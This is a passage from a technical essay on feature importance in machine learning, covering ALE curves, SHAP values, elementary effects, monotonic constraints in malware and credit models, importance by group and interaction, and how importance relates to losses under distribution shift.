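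ALE curves therefore describe the model where there is data. They are less suitable for large manipulations of a feature, because the steps in different intervals come from different people, and the whole curve may not describe any one person.

### Signed SHAP values

Each SHAP value has a sign, which SHAP importance discards by averaging absolute values. With independent features, the signed values of each feature average to zero over the population, so an analyst has to plot the individual values instead. Almeida recommends a beeswarm plot, which has a row of dots for each feature. A dot's position shows the feature's SHAP value for one case, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low.

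As with SAGE, the effect of correlation depends on how the analyst fills in missing features. If the analyst draws them from their overall distribution, the SHAP values describe the model. Drawing them from their distribution given the known features also gives credit to features that the model doesn't use. For $f = X_1$ and a correlation of 0.9, the second method gives $X_2$ a SHAP value of $0.45x_2$, so a high $X_2$ appears to help the applicant even though the model never uses it. For this case, Zhu and Apley derive average squared SHAP values of 0.39 for $X_1$ and 0.20 for $X_2$, where the 0.20 comes from the correlation between the two features in the population.

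### Elementary effects

The Morris method came up earlier as a remedy for models with jumps. Max Morris proposed it in 1991, and engineers use it when a model takes hours to run. It summarises "elementary effects", or slopes over a fixed step $\Delta$:

$$d_j(x) = \frac{f(x+\Delta e_j) - f(x)}{\Delta}.$$

The analyst starts at a random point on a grid and changes one feature by $\Delta$. She keeps that change and moves the next feature, until each has moved once. This takes one more run than there are features and gives one elementary effect per feature. She then repeats the process from other starting points, typically 5 to 15. With 20 features and ten starting points, the method needs 210 runs, compared with 21,000 for the total Sobol indices in the earlier example.

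Three numbers summarise the effects of each feature. The mean $\mu$ gives the average direction. Effects of opposite sign cancel in $\mu$, so the mean absolute effect $\mu^*$ was later added to the method to give the average size. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much the effect varies, either because it is curved or because it depends on other features. If $\mu^*$ equals the absolute value of $\mu$, every step moved the output in the same direction.

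Together, $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ can be used to estimate how much people gain by manipulating a feature. Suppose people can only raise the feature, and do so only if it helps them. Their average gain per unit is then about $(\mu^*+\mu)/2$, which counts the positive effects and treats the negative ones as zero. If they can only lower the feature, the average gain is about $(\mu^*-\mu)/2$.

Like partial dependence, elementary effects describe the model. The grid ignores correlations between features, so many of its points may be impossible cases. An evenly spaced grid also gives rare values as much weight as common ones.

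### A feature with no average effect

An average effect curve can be flat even when the feature affects the output. If $f = X_1X_2$, where the features are independent and standard normal, raising $X_1$ by one unit changes the output by $X_2$. This change is positive for half the population and negative for the other half, so it averages to zero.

| Measure for $X_1$ | Result |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence curve | flat at 0 |
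| ALE curve | flat at 0 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0 |
| Mean elementary effect $\mu$ | 0 |
| Mean absolute elementary effect $\mu^*$ | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of elementary effects $\sigma$ | 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 1 |
| Individual curve | straight line with slope $x_2$ |
| Signed SHAP value | $x_1x_2/2$ |

If people can raise $X_1$ by one unit and do so only when it helps, they gain 0.40 on average, and a person with $x_2 = 2$ gains 2. Yet $X_1$ looks harmless on the first four measures. The example also shows a problem with one of Almeida's proposed defences, which replaces easily manipulated values with "neutral" ones found on a partial dependence plot. In this example every value of $X_1$ looks neutral, but entering 0 for everybody makes the output zero, while entering 2 makes it $2X_2$.

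Signed SHAP values show that the model uses $X_1$, but their sign doesn't show whether increasing $X_1$ would raise or lower a person's output. A person with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and a person with $x_1 = x_2 = -1$ both have an output of 1 and a SHAP value of 0.5 for $X_1$. Increasing $X_1$ raises the first person's output, while decreasing it raises the second's. Their individual curves show this directly, since the first slopes up and the second slopes down.

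If the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the partial dependence curve stays flat but the ALE curve becomes $0.45x_1^2$, apart from a constant. People with a low $X_1$ usually have a low $X_2$ as well, so lowering $X_1$ further usually raises their output. The ALE curve therefore describes small changes correctly for typical people, but not large ones. If a person with $x_1 = x_2 = -2$ reports an $X_1$ of 2, the output falls from 4 to −4, although the ALE curve has the same height at both values of $x_1$.

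### An importance measure built from accumulated local effects

The simplest way to turn an ALE curve into a score is to take its variance, but this gives zero in the product example. Zhu and Apley's measure, published in December 2025, therefore keeps the changes of individual cases separate. It forms a path by joining one change from each interval end to end, builds many paths this way, and takes the variance over all of them. The result is never smaller than the variance of the ALE curve, and the two are equal only if the feature has no interactions. In the product example with independent features, the paths are straight lines with different slopes and the measure is 1, which equals the total contribution to variance.

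The result depends on which changes the analyst joins. One version joins the smallest change from each interval into one path, the second smallest into another, and so on. This exaggerates the importance of features in models with jagged outputs, such as random forests, because it collects the accidental dips in one path and the accidental rises in another. A second version uses a tree to join cases that are alike in the other features, especially features that interact with the one being studied.

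One test had 10,000 cases and four features. The first three had separate effects of equal variance, $X_1$ and $X_2$ also interacted, and $X_4$ had no effect. $X_2$ and $X_3$ had a correlation of 0.9. Zhu and Apley fitted three models, each of which explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation. The table compares the second version of their measure with permutation importance, both computed on the training data. All values are square roots. Permutation importance was halved before taking the root, so that a perfect model would give the same numbers for both measures.

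| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Path measure, neural network | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
| Path measure, boosted trees | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| Path measure, random forest | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| Permutation, neural network | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| Permutation, boosted trees | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| Permutation, random forest | 1.62 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 0.11 |

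The path measure was close to the true rule for all three models. Permutation importance ranked $X_3$ above $X_2$ in the forest, and SHAP importance (with squared values) did so in both tree models.

A smaller test used neural networks fitted to 100 data sets of 200 cases each, with two almost equally important features whose correlation was about 0.97. The most extreme pair of scores from a single data set was 0.689 and 0.005 for SHAP importance, and 0.202 and 0.379 for the path measure. Zhu and Apley attribute the difference to extrapolation, which their measure avoids.

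Zhu and Apley want to know how features affect predictions for realistic cases, and the path measure did better at this. But if someone falsifies $X_2$ alone, or a broken sensor corrupts it, the forest's erratic response is part of the risk.

Path measures do account for correlations that break. Suppose $f = X_1 + X_2$, where each feature has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.95. The output's variance is then only 0.1, so a score that divides up this variance would give each feature about 0.05. The path measure gives each a score of 1, which better reflects the effect of changing one feature alone.

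Zhu and Apley also analysed hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Whether a day was a working day had little effect on average (0.09) but the second-highest total score (0.56), because it interacts with the hour. Rentals peak in the morning and evening only on working days. The path measure took at most about three seconds per feature in their larger examples, compared with 10 to 60 seconds for permutation importance with 50 shuffles and 12 to 40 minutes for SHAP. But the measure is a variance, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect, and an analyst still needs the curves for that.

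### Forcing the model to respond in one direction

A developer can fix the direction in advance with a monotonic constraint instead of checking it afterwards. The constraint forces the output never to fall, or never to rise, as a given feature increases. Its clearest use against manipulation is in detecting malicious software. Many detectors work from a list of features found in a program, such as the permissions it requests. Attackers avoid removing the parts that do the damage, but they can easily add harmless code.

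Suppose a detector gives a dangerous permission 5 points and each of several ordinary features −1, and flags programs that score above 0. An attacker can lower a malicious program's score from 5 to −1 by adding six ordinary features. If the developer forbids negative weights, adding features can no longer lower the score. But a legitimate program with the same permission and six ordinary features, which used to score −1, now scores 5 and triggers a false alarm.

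Such attacks have worked on real detectors. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that earlier researchers cut one detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33% by inserting content into malicious PDF files. An earlier detector that used the monotone defence lost about 13% of its detection rate.

Herzog and colleagues try to reduce this cost with a detector called MalSets. It converts the text of each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position across all the program's features. It then adds up these maxima with weights that can't be negative. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so for a program with features $S$ and any added features $o$,

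$$f(S \cup o) \ge f(S).$$

Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on Android apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating it every month. Attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None of the five attack methods evaded MalSets, including one with full knowledge of the model. Herzog and colleagues also report that MalSets matched the best detectors when nobody attacked. Its resistance to these attacks follows from the inequality, so the test mainly confirms that the system works as designed. Its performance without attacks is more informative, because it suggests that the large loss of accuracy in earlier monotone detectors was avoidable.

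The guarantee covers only attacks that add features, and Herzog and colleagues exclude those that remove or disguise them. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonic classifiers had the strongest proven resistance to insertions, but models trained against both insertions and deletions were harder to evade when attackers could make any change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust classifier can take a monotonic form after a suitable change of features. In principle, then, requiring monotonicity needn't reduce accuracy any more than requiring robustness does, but a developer still has to find the right features.

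There is less evidence from outside security. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) compared handwritten-digit classifiers with and without monotonic constraints. Their accuracy on clean images was almost the same, and the constrained networks did better under attacks of different sizes. The constraints applied to two units inside the network instead of to the pixels, so they don't guarantee how adding ink to an image would change the output.

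Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much accuracy credit models lose under constraints such as "more debt never lowers the predicted risk". He fitted gradient boosting models with and without such constraints, using three software libraries and five public data sets. He reported the loss as a percentage of the unconstrained AUC, so a 1% loss takes an AUC from 0.800 to 0.792.

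| Data set | Training cases | Constrained features | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |

The constraints reduced performance most for the Polish companies, where the squared error of the predicted probabilities also rose by about 13%. Koklev concludes that constraints reduce performance little in large data sets and more in smaller ones with many constrained features. Five data sets are too few to separate the effect of data set size from that of the number of constrained features, and the German result, with only 300 test cases, is too uncertain to help.

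The benchmark measures the loss of predictive performance from the constraints but not their protection against manipulation, which may be small in lending. A malware detector penalises additions, which are the changes attackers can make. A typical credit constraint does the opposite for income. It ensures that a higher reported income never raises the predicted risk, so overstating income never worsens an applicant's score. Constraints do remove accidental loopholes, such as a range in which reporting an extra debt improves the score. But they give real protection only for features that people can easily worsen but not improve, such as the number of loans in a credit register.

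A constraint also fixes the direction of an effect without limiting its size. A model whose score jumps by 200 points at an income of £30,000 satisfies the constraint, but an applicant who earns £29,500 then has a strong incentive to report £30,000.

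## Breakdowns by group and interaction: what one ranking hides

Most importance scores average over everyone in the data, so a feature that matters a lot for a few people can rank below one that matters a little for everyone.

### A feature that matters to one person in ten

Suppose a lender's model gives income a weight of 1 for every applicant. It gives savings a weight of 2.5 for the self-employed, who make up a tenth of applicants, and a weight of 0 for everyone else. Income $A$ and savings $B$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and are independent of each other and of self-employment. If $G$ is 1 for the self-employed and 0 for others, the output is $f = A + 2.5\,GB$.

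| Contribution to output variance | Income $A$ | Savings $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1 | 0.625 |
| Self-employed | 1 | 6.25 |
| Everyone else | 1 | 0 |

The overall figure for savings is a tenth of 6.25. For a perfect model, permutation importance is twice each figure in the table, so switching between the two kinds of score doesn't change the rankings, with income first overall and savings first among the self-employed.

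The ranking reverses among the self-employed, the group for which the model is most vulnerable. Its output varies about seven times as much among them as among other applicants (7.25 versus 1). A self-employed applicant who overstates savings by one unit raises the model's output by 2.5, compared with 1 for overstating income. Savings also overtake income in the overall ranking once the self-employed make up more than 16% of applicants, with no change to the model.

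When a model is wrong about some groups, a ranking by lost accuracy can hide more than a ranking by output variance. Suppose a model gives a feature a weight of 1 for everybody, but the true weight is 1 for half the population and −1 for the other half. The permutation importance is 2 in one half and −2 in the other, so the overall score is 0. The feature's contribution to output variance can't be negative, so it can't cancel between groups, and here it is 1 in each half and 1 overall.

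### Penguins by species

Molnar breaks feature importance down by group in *Permutation Feature Importance*. He trained three logistic regressions to predict the sex of penguins, one for each species, and treated them as a single model with species as a feature. Ordinary shuffling can give an Adelie the body mass of a Gentoo, a heavier species. Molnar therefore also shuffled the values within each species, which gives every feature a separate score for each species.

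Shuffling within species also produces fewer impossible combinations of body mass and flipper length, because the two are less correlated within a species than across all penguins. It still produces some, such as a 4,000-gram Gentoo with 230-millimetre flippers. An analyst can split the data this way by any variable, including one the model doesn't use.

According to the chapter's text, body mass is highly important for Gentoos, less so for Adelies and much less so for Chinstraps, but according to the plot's caption, the results are similar to the overall scores and differ little between species. Both could be true if the features rank in about the same order for each species and only the sizes of their scores differ, but Molnar doesn't explain the discrepancy.

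The ratio form of permutation importance also makes such comparisons difficult, because it divides by each group's own baseline loss. Suppose shuffling body mass raises the loss by 0.5 in each of two species, from 0.05 to 0.55 in one and from 0.25 to 0.75 in the other. The ratios are 11 and 3, although the added loss is the same. An analyst comparing groups should report the difference in loss as well as the ratio.

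### Finding the groups

Species is an obvious way to split penguins, but a lender may not know which groups of applicants to look at separately. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.5 billion ways to define a group, because each definition can require, exclude or ignore each attribute.

Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search such groups automatically. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the signed score of feature $j$ for one case, such as its SHAP value, they look for the group $g$ with the largest gap

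$$\left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{x\in g}\phi_j(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\phi_j(x)\right|.$$

The method defines groups using only protected attributes such as race, sex and age, and each group contains between 1% and 25% of the cases. Finding the best group is intractable in the worst case, so the method breaks the search into a series of ordinary classification problems.

In one test, a random forest predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The number of previous offences had a much higher average SHAP value in a group made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training data. The forest was about 1% less accurate for this group. A separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%. In about half of the tests, combining several protected attributes revealed larger gaps than using one at a time.

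The most striking figure in the paper is less convincing. Chang and colleagues found a group in US census data for which age was 225 times as important as for the whole population. They scored importance with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case. These scores are signed, so positive and negative values cancel in the average. The population average for age was −0.0007, and dividing by a number so close to zero can produce almost any ratio.

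Signed averages can also hide a feature that matters. In the lending example, savings average zero in every group, so their average SHAP value is also zero and the search would miss them. Signed averages can also show a large gap for a feature that the model treats the same way for everyone. If a model gives age the same weight for everyone, a group of older people will still have a large gap. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between the feature and the protected attributes can account for part of a gap. Averaging absolute SHAP values keeps positive and negative values from cancelling out. Savings then score 1.10 among the self-employed and 0.20 overall, while income scores 0.80 in both cases.

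Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, choose groups by a different rule. They split the data, as a decision tree does, into regions where different importance methods agree. One of their examples is

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4,$$

where $X_2$ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability and $X_4$ tends to be higher when $X_3$ is. The average effect of $X_1$ is zero, yet a score that includes interactions ranks it highly. After a split on $X_2$, the slope of $X_1$ is 3 in one region and −3 in the other, and all the methods agree on its effect. A split on $X_3$ removes the disagreement that comes from its correlation with $X_4$.

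Herbinger and colleagues prove that, for independent features, the disagreement between counting interactions in full and ignoring them equals each feature's total contribution to variance minus its first-order contribution, summed over all features. In the lending example, this sum is 1.125. It falls to zero after a split by employment, so the method would find the self-employed group without anyone specifying it in advance.

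The feature used for the split then disappears from the rankings, because it is constant within each group. This omission is dangerous if people can change the feature. An employee who claims to be self-employed changes the model's output by 2.5 times his savings, but employment has an importance of zero in the rankings for both employees and the self-employed. An auditor therefore needs to keep the splitting feature's overall importance next to the group rankings.

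### Interactions counted twice

Molnar notes that permutation importance, like the total Sobol index, counts each interaction in full for every feature involved. The scores can therefore add up to more than the total drop in performance.

*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (Ruess, 2024) analyses a small rule that shows how this works. The rule has three independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output equals $X_2$ when $X_1$ is 1, and $X_3$ when $X_1$ is 0. The next table compares four scores for a model that follows this rule perfectly.

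| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Total Sobol index | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150% |
| Shapley effect | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling, in points | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |

Shuffling all three columns together costs only 50 points of accuracy, because the model is then guessing. The other 25 points in the sum come from counting interactions twice. Shapley effects avoid this by splitting each interaction equally. (The paper prints a value for $X_1$ that is half as large, but the terms of its own calculation give 25%.)

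Counting each interaction in full for every feature involved gives the right answer when a fault affects one column. Scrambling $X_1$ alone lowers the model's accuracy by 25 points, the same as scrambling $X_2$ alone, although $X_1$ has a smaller Shapley effect. Dividing the interactions among the features is more useful for explaining where the variance comes from.

The table doesn't show that $X_2$ is decisive when $X_1$ is 1 and irrelevant when $X_1$ is 0. To find this, the analyst needs scores for pairs of features. The second-order Sobol index gives the share of variance due to the interaction of two features alone. It is 25% for $X_1$ with $X_2$, 25% for $X_1$ with $X_3$, and 0% for $X_2$ with $X_3$, which suggests splitting the data on $X_1$. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs to examine. Ruess uses "second-order" for an index that also includes the separate effects of both features,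 so it is 50% for $X_2$ and $X_3$ even though they don't interact.

Shapley-Owen effects extend the Shapley rule to pairs and larger sets. If $v(S)$ is the variance that a set of features explains, the effect for a pair is the average, over all sets $S$ of other features, of

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S).$$

The interaction between two features is what they add together beyond what each adds separately. Ruess proposes a measure of it for fairness audits and illustrates the need for it with a discrimination case brought by Black women. The case failed because the employer had hired women, all of them white. Looking at sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

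The paper is theoretical and tests no real decisions. It shows how to compute the effects with a known limit on the error, by approximating the model with a sum of polynomials that can be reused for every set of features. The Shapley-Owen effect of $X_2$ and $X_3$ is zero, which means only that the two features don't interact. Shuffling both of them lowers accuracy by 50 points, as much as shuffling all the features. Ruess is therefore wrong to conclude that the pair has no effect on the outcome and that the rule is completely unbiased with respect to it.

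Ruess also argues that, given a few reasonable conditions, Shapley-Owen effects are the only way to measure fairness, and suggests limiting the effects of sensitive features. But these limits would apply to averages. In the lending example, the Shapley effect of savings is 21% of the output variance across all applicants, but savings account for 86% among the self-employed. A 25% limit would allow this model, although its decisions depend mainly on savings for the one applicant in ten who is self-employed.

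### Near-copies and scores for groups of features

Some trees in Molnar's random forest use one of the two temperature readings and some use the other, so the importance is split between them. Both readings can then drop out of the top three features that the analyst checks for measurement errors.

Rank can fall further than the word "sharing" suggests. Suppose a perfect linear model gives a single temperature reading with variance 1 a weight of 2. Its permutation importance is 8, and three other features score 5, 4 and 3. If the model instead uses two almost identical readings with a weight of 1 each, shuffling one of them moves the prediction half as far, so the squared movement is a quarter as large. Each reading then scores 2, for a total of only 4, and temperature drops from first place to joint fourth.

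The low scores are correct if the two readings come from separate thermometers that fail independently. An error of variance 1 in one reading then raises the squared error by 1, compared with 4 when the model relied on a single reading. If both readings come from the same thermometer, one fault affects both columns and the squared error still rises by 4.

For faults of this kind, the analyst can score the readings as a group. SLDS LMU's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, a set of lecture slides, defines this score as it does for a single feature, except that the analyst shuffles all the columns in the group before measuring the new error. If the analyst moves both temperatures together from one day to another, the pair stays realistic and scores 8. scikit-explain, a Python package, includes grouped permutation importance, Sobol indices and several measures of interaction.

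Analysts can group features by possible causes of trouble as well as by correlation. A lender might put the entries that applicants fill in themselves in one group and those from a credit register in another. Each group's score then shows how much accuracy depends on that source, but not which entry matters most. The output-based version measures the average squared change in the output for the same groups.

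Comparing a group's score with the sum of its members' scores can also reveal overlap or interaction between features. For the two temperatures, the joint score is 8 and the sum is only 4, because each reading can substitute for the other. For $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the rule with three inputs, shuffling both gives a score of 37.5 points, less than the sum of 50, because their interaction counts twice in the sum. A joint score close to the sum usually means that the features neither interact nor overlap much, but the two effects can also cancel.

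### Charts and partial orders

Simulation decomposition shows interactions in a chart instead of a score:

1. Choose two or three inputs, usually those with the highest sensitivity indices.
2. Divide each numerical input into states, such as low, medium and high, with equal numbers of cases. For an input with categories, use the categories.
3. Treat every combination of states as a scenario and assign each case to one.
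4. Draw a histogram of the model's outputs, with a different colour for each scenario.

In the lending example, dividing the cases by employment and by three levels of savings gives six scenarios. For employees, the colours for the three savings levels overlap. For the self-employed, the outputs centre on about −2.7, 0 and 2.7, so the colours are clearly separate. The chart becomes hard to read with more than three inputs, and it shows little if the output is only yes or no. It also needs many cases, because out of 1,000 applicants only about 33 would fall into each self-employed scenario.

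A report can also keep more information by printing an interval of ranks for each feature, from its best to its worst rank across refits or groups. For the 21 electrospinning models described earlier, the interval is 1 to 1 for solution concentration and 2 to 4 for each of the other settings, so only first place is the same in every model. But intervals can hide an order that never changes. If feature A ranks first in one model and second in another, while feature B ranks second and then third, their intervals overlap even though B always ranks below A.

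Partial orders keep this information. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) consider all models of a given type whose error is below a chosen limit. They rank one feature above another only if it ranks higher in all of these models, and otherwise leave the pair unranked. They also omit any feature whose effect is positive in some models and negative in others. Their method explains individual predictions and uses SHAP values or a related score based on slopes.

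They illustrate the idea with five neural networks fitted to 1,000 artificial cases. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, played exactly symmetrical roles, $x_3$ had a smaller effect and $x_4$ had none. For the prediction they examined, the average of the networks had SHAP values of 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, which wrongly suggests that $x_2$ matters more. Four networks ranked $x_2$ higher, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked $x_1$ higher. The partial order places $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$ without ranking the two against each other, and omits $x_4$.

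In a test on US census data, Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 decision trees to predict who earned more than $50,000, and considered every forest made from at least 798 of them. For one person with a high predicted chance of earning that much, all these forests ranked years of education first and marital status second, but the method could not rank age, occupation and working hours against one another. Across the test cases they explained, the method still supported about 54% of the statements that a single model would have supported.

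For a woman with a low predicted chance, sex had almost no influence in any of these forests. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use such a result in court to argue that none of its models rely on sex. That argument is too strong, because the forests are all built from the same 1,000 trees. The census data also record whether a person is a husband or a wife, so a model can respond to sex through that column.

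Requiring every model to agree avoids the contradictory results that majority votes can produce, although one dissenting model in 1,000 is then enough to leave a pair unranked. Suppose three models rank the features as income, age, debt; as age, debt, income; and as debt, income, age. Two of the three put income above age, two put age above debt, and two put debt above income, so no single ranking can match all three majorities.

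An auditor of a single model can apply the same rule to groups of people instead of models. In the lending example, income ranks above savings for employees but below savings for the self-employed, so the auditor would leave the two unranked. This would warn the reader that their order depends on the applicant.

### When one ranking is enough

A single ranking is short, and a team can easily compare this year's with last year's. Molnar counts the "highly compressed" view of a model as a strength of permutation importance. Even simulation decomposition usually starts from a ranking, which narrows many inputs to two or three.

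An overall score can also rule out large effects in sizeable groups. Suppose the features are independent, and a group makes up a share $p$ of the population and is defined by features other than $j$. Since the total contribution to output variance is an average of amounts that can't be negative,

$$\text{contribution of } j \text{ within the group} \le \frac{\text{total contribution of } j \text{ overall}}{p}.$$

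Savings reach this limit in the lending example, because $0.625/0.1 = 6.25$. A feature with an overall contribution of 0.01 can contribute at most 0.1 in any group that contains a tenth of the population, so an analyst can usually drop it from further study, although it could still matter in a very small group. The limit doesn't apply to permutation importance, because negative scores in one group can cancel positive scores in another, or to first-order indices, because they leave out interactions.

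The evidence from Chang and colleagues also suggests that most features don't need a breakdown. In all their data sets, a few features had large gaps between a group and the whole population, and the rest had much smaller gaps.

Scores broken down by group are also less reliable. With 20 features and ten equal groups, there are 200 scores, each based on a tenth of the data, so the random errors are about three times as large as for the overall scores. Some group will probably seem unusual by chance. Chang and colleagues guard against this by measuring each gap on test data they didn't use to find the group.

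## Evidence from changed populations and lending models

When a lender moves into a new region or a recession begins, its credit model may lose accuracy. An importance ranking computed on the old data may show in advance which features will cause the loss, depending on what changes.

A population can change in its features or in its outcome relation, meaning how the outcome depends on the features. If the features change, more applicants may have low incomes, for example, while people with any given income and debts default as often as before. If the outcome relation changes, applicants may have the same mix of incomes and debts as before, but those with a given income and debts default more often. Real changes usually combine the two.

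### Scores computed before the change

In the earlier example, the outcome is $Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, the features are independent standard normals, and the model $f = 2X_1 + X_2$ has both weights right. The permutation importances are 8 and 2, and the contributions to output variance are 4 and 1. Now suppose the true weights change while the features and the model stay the same. If the weight of $X_1$ falls from 2 to 1, the mean squared error rises by 1. If the weight of $X_2$ falls from 1 to −1 instead, the error rises by 4. The old data are identical in both cases, so no score computed from them can show which change will happen.

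Even a feature that scores zero on both measures can cause a later loss of accuracy. If the model ignores $X_3$ because $X_3$ has no effect on the outcome, and the outcome later starts to rise by 1 for each unit of $X_3$, the error rises by 1.

The scores become informative again once the new outcomes are known. Recomputed on the new data, the permutation importance is 4 for $X_1$ in the first case and −2 for $X_2$ in the second, while the contributions to output variance are still 4 and 1. The earlier formula for detecting wrong weights combines the two scores and gives 1 and 4, which equal the increases in error.

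### How often the outcome relation changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of the accuracy loss in real tables comes from each kind of change. They used US census records and traffic data, and fitted 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations. To split a loss, they compared the old and new populations on the kinds of case that are common in both:

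1. Train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones.
2. Use its output to reweight both samples, so that they have the same mix of features.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on each reweighted sample. Since the features now match, the difference comes from the outcome relation.
4. Attribute the rest of the loss to the change in the features.

The next table shows results for the best XGBoost model in each setting. Its last column shows how well a straight line predicts accuracy in the new population from accuracy in the old one, across all configurations.

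| Task and change | Accuracy lost, in points | Share from outcome relation | $R^2$, old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
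| Severe road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last setting by changing the proportions of younger and older Californians. The outcome relation caused most of the loss in every natural setting except the comparison over time. It also caused more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs of populations with a loss of over 8 points. Liu and colleagues report 169 such pairs, but that appears to be the number of all pairs in the natural settings, regardless of loss. No whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%, though 41 out of 47 does.

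The last column also affects the measure of "effective robustness" introduced at the start, which compares a model's accuracy after the shift with the accuracy expected of an ordinary model. Accuracy in California is almost no help in predicting accuracy in Oregon.

### A feature that mattered only after the move

In the income model, a feature that was nearly useless before the population changed became decisive afterward. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and in Puerto Rico it did especially badly for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, so Liu and colleagues suspected that language was involved and added a census question about English proficiency to the features.

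| Accuracy | Without English proficiency | With English proficiency |
|---|---|---|
| California | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Puerto Rico | 71.4% | 79.7% |

Including this feature improved accuracy by 0.1 points in California and 8.3 points in Puerto Rico. It brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so even a perfect ranking of features for one destination could be wrong for another.

The English proficiency example also shows that the distinction between the two kinds of change depends on which features the table contains. Without this column, people with the same recorded features earn different amounts in the two places, which looks like a change in the outcome relation. Adding it turns much of this difference into a change in the features, which the model can handle. Liu and colleagues call the case study a heuristic illustration. They chose the feature after seeing where the model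 failed, so a lender could not have relied on the same reasoning before entering Puerto Rico.

They also tested an easier remedy than finding a new feature. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records from the group with the largest discrepancy improved accuracy more than adding 250 randomly chosen ones.

### Assigning a loss to its causes afterwards

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, developed a more detailed way to divide up a loss that has already happened. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence others. Each variable has a distribution given its direct causes. For example, these might be the distributions of age, of blood pressure given age, and of deaths given both.

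These distributions are the players in a Shapley calculation. The value of a set of distributions is how much the model's loss would increase if only those distributions changed to their new form. No real population has changed in just this way, so the method reweights the old cases to imitate one that has. The Shapley rule then divides the total increase in loss among the distributions.

In a simple case, a feature has variance $\sigma^2$, its mean changes from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$, and its true weight changes from $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$, while the model keeps a weight of $c$. With squared error, the credits are

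$$\text{feature:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)\big[(\beta_2-c)^2+(\beta_1-c)^2\big],$$

$$\text{outcome relation:}\quad \big(\sigma^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2^2\big)\big[(\beta_2-c)^2-(\beta_1-c)^2\big].$$

Suppose that the model is correct at first, with $c=\beta_1=1$, and that the feature starts with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Change | Rise in loss | Credit to feature | Credit to outcome relation |
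|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True weight falls to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The permutation importance before the change is 2 in every row. The change in the mean does not increase the loss by itself, but it does if the weight changes too, because the model then applies the wrong weight to larger values. The Shapley rule splits this extra loss of 4 equally between the two changes.

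Zhang and colleagues also tried a shortcut that uses an ordinary importance score. It finds the features whose distributions have changed, computes their SHAP importance on the new data, and scales the scores to add up to the loss. The shortcut gave wrong answers on data in which the researchers knew what had changed, partly because it can attribute the loss only to features the model uses, and never to a change in the outcome relation. The test gave importance scores an advantage by using data from after the change.

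In a trial closer to practical use, the researchers trained a model to predict deaths among intensive care patients in the Midwest, then applied it to patients in the South. They removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known difference in age. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366 in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to age.

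Age was certainly one of the causes, but nobody knew its correct share. When the researchers then added older Midwestern patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%, which partly supports the share of about 30% assigned to age. The other 70% of the loss is harder to verify, and the sample from the South had only 250 patients.

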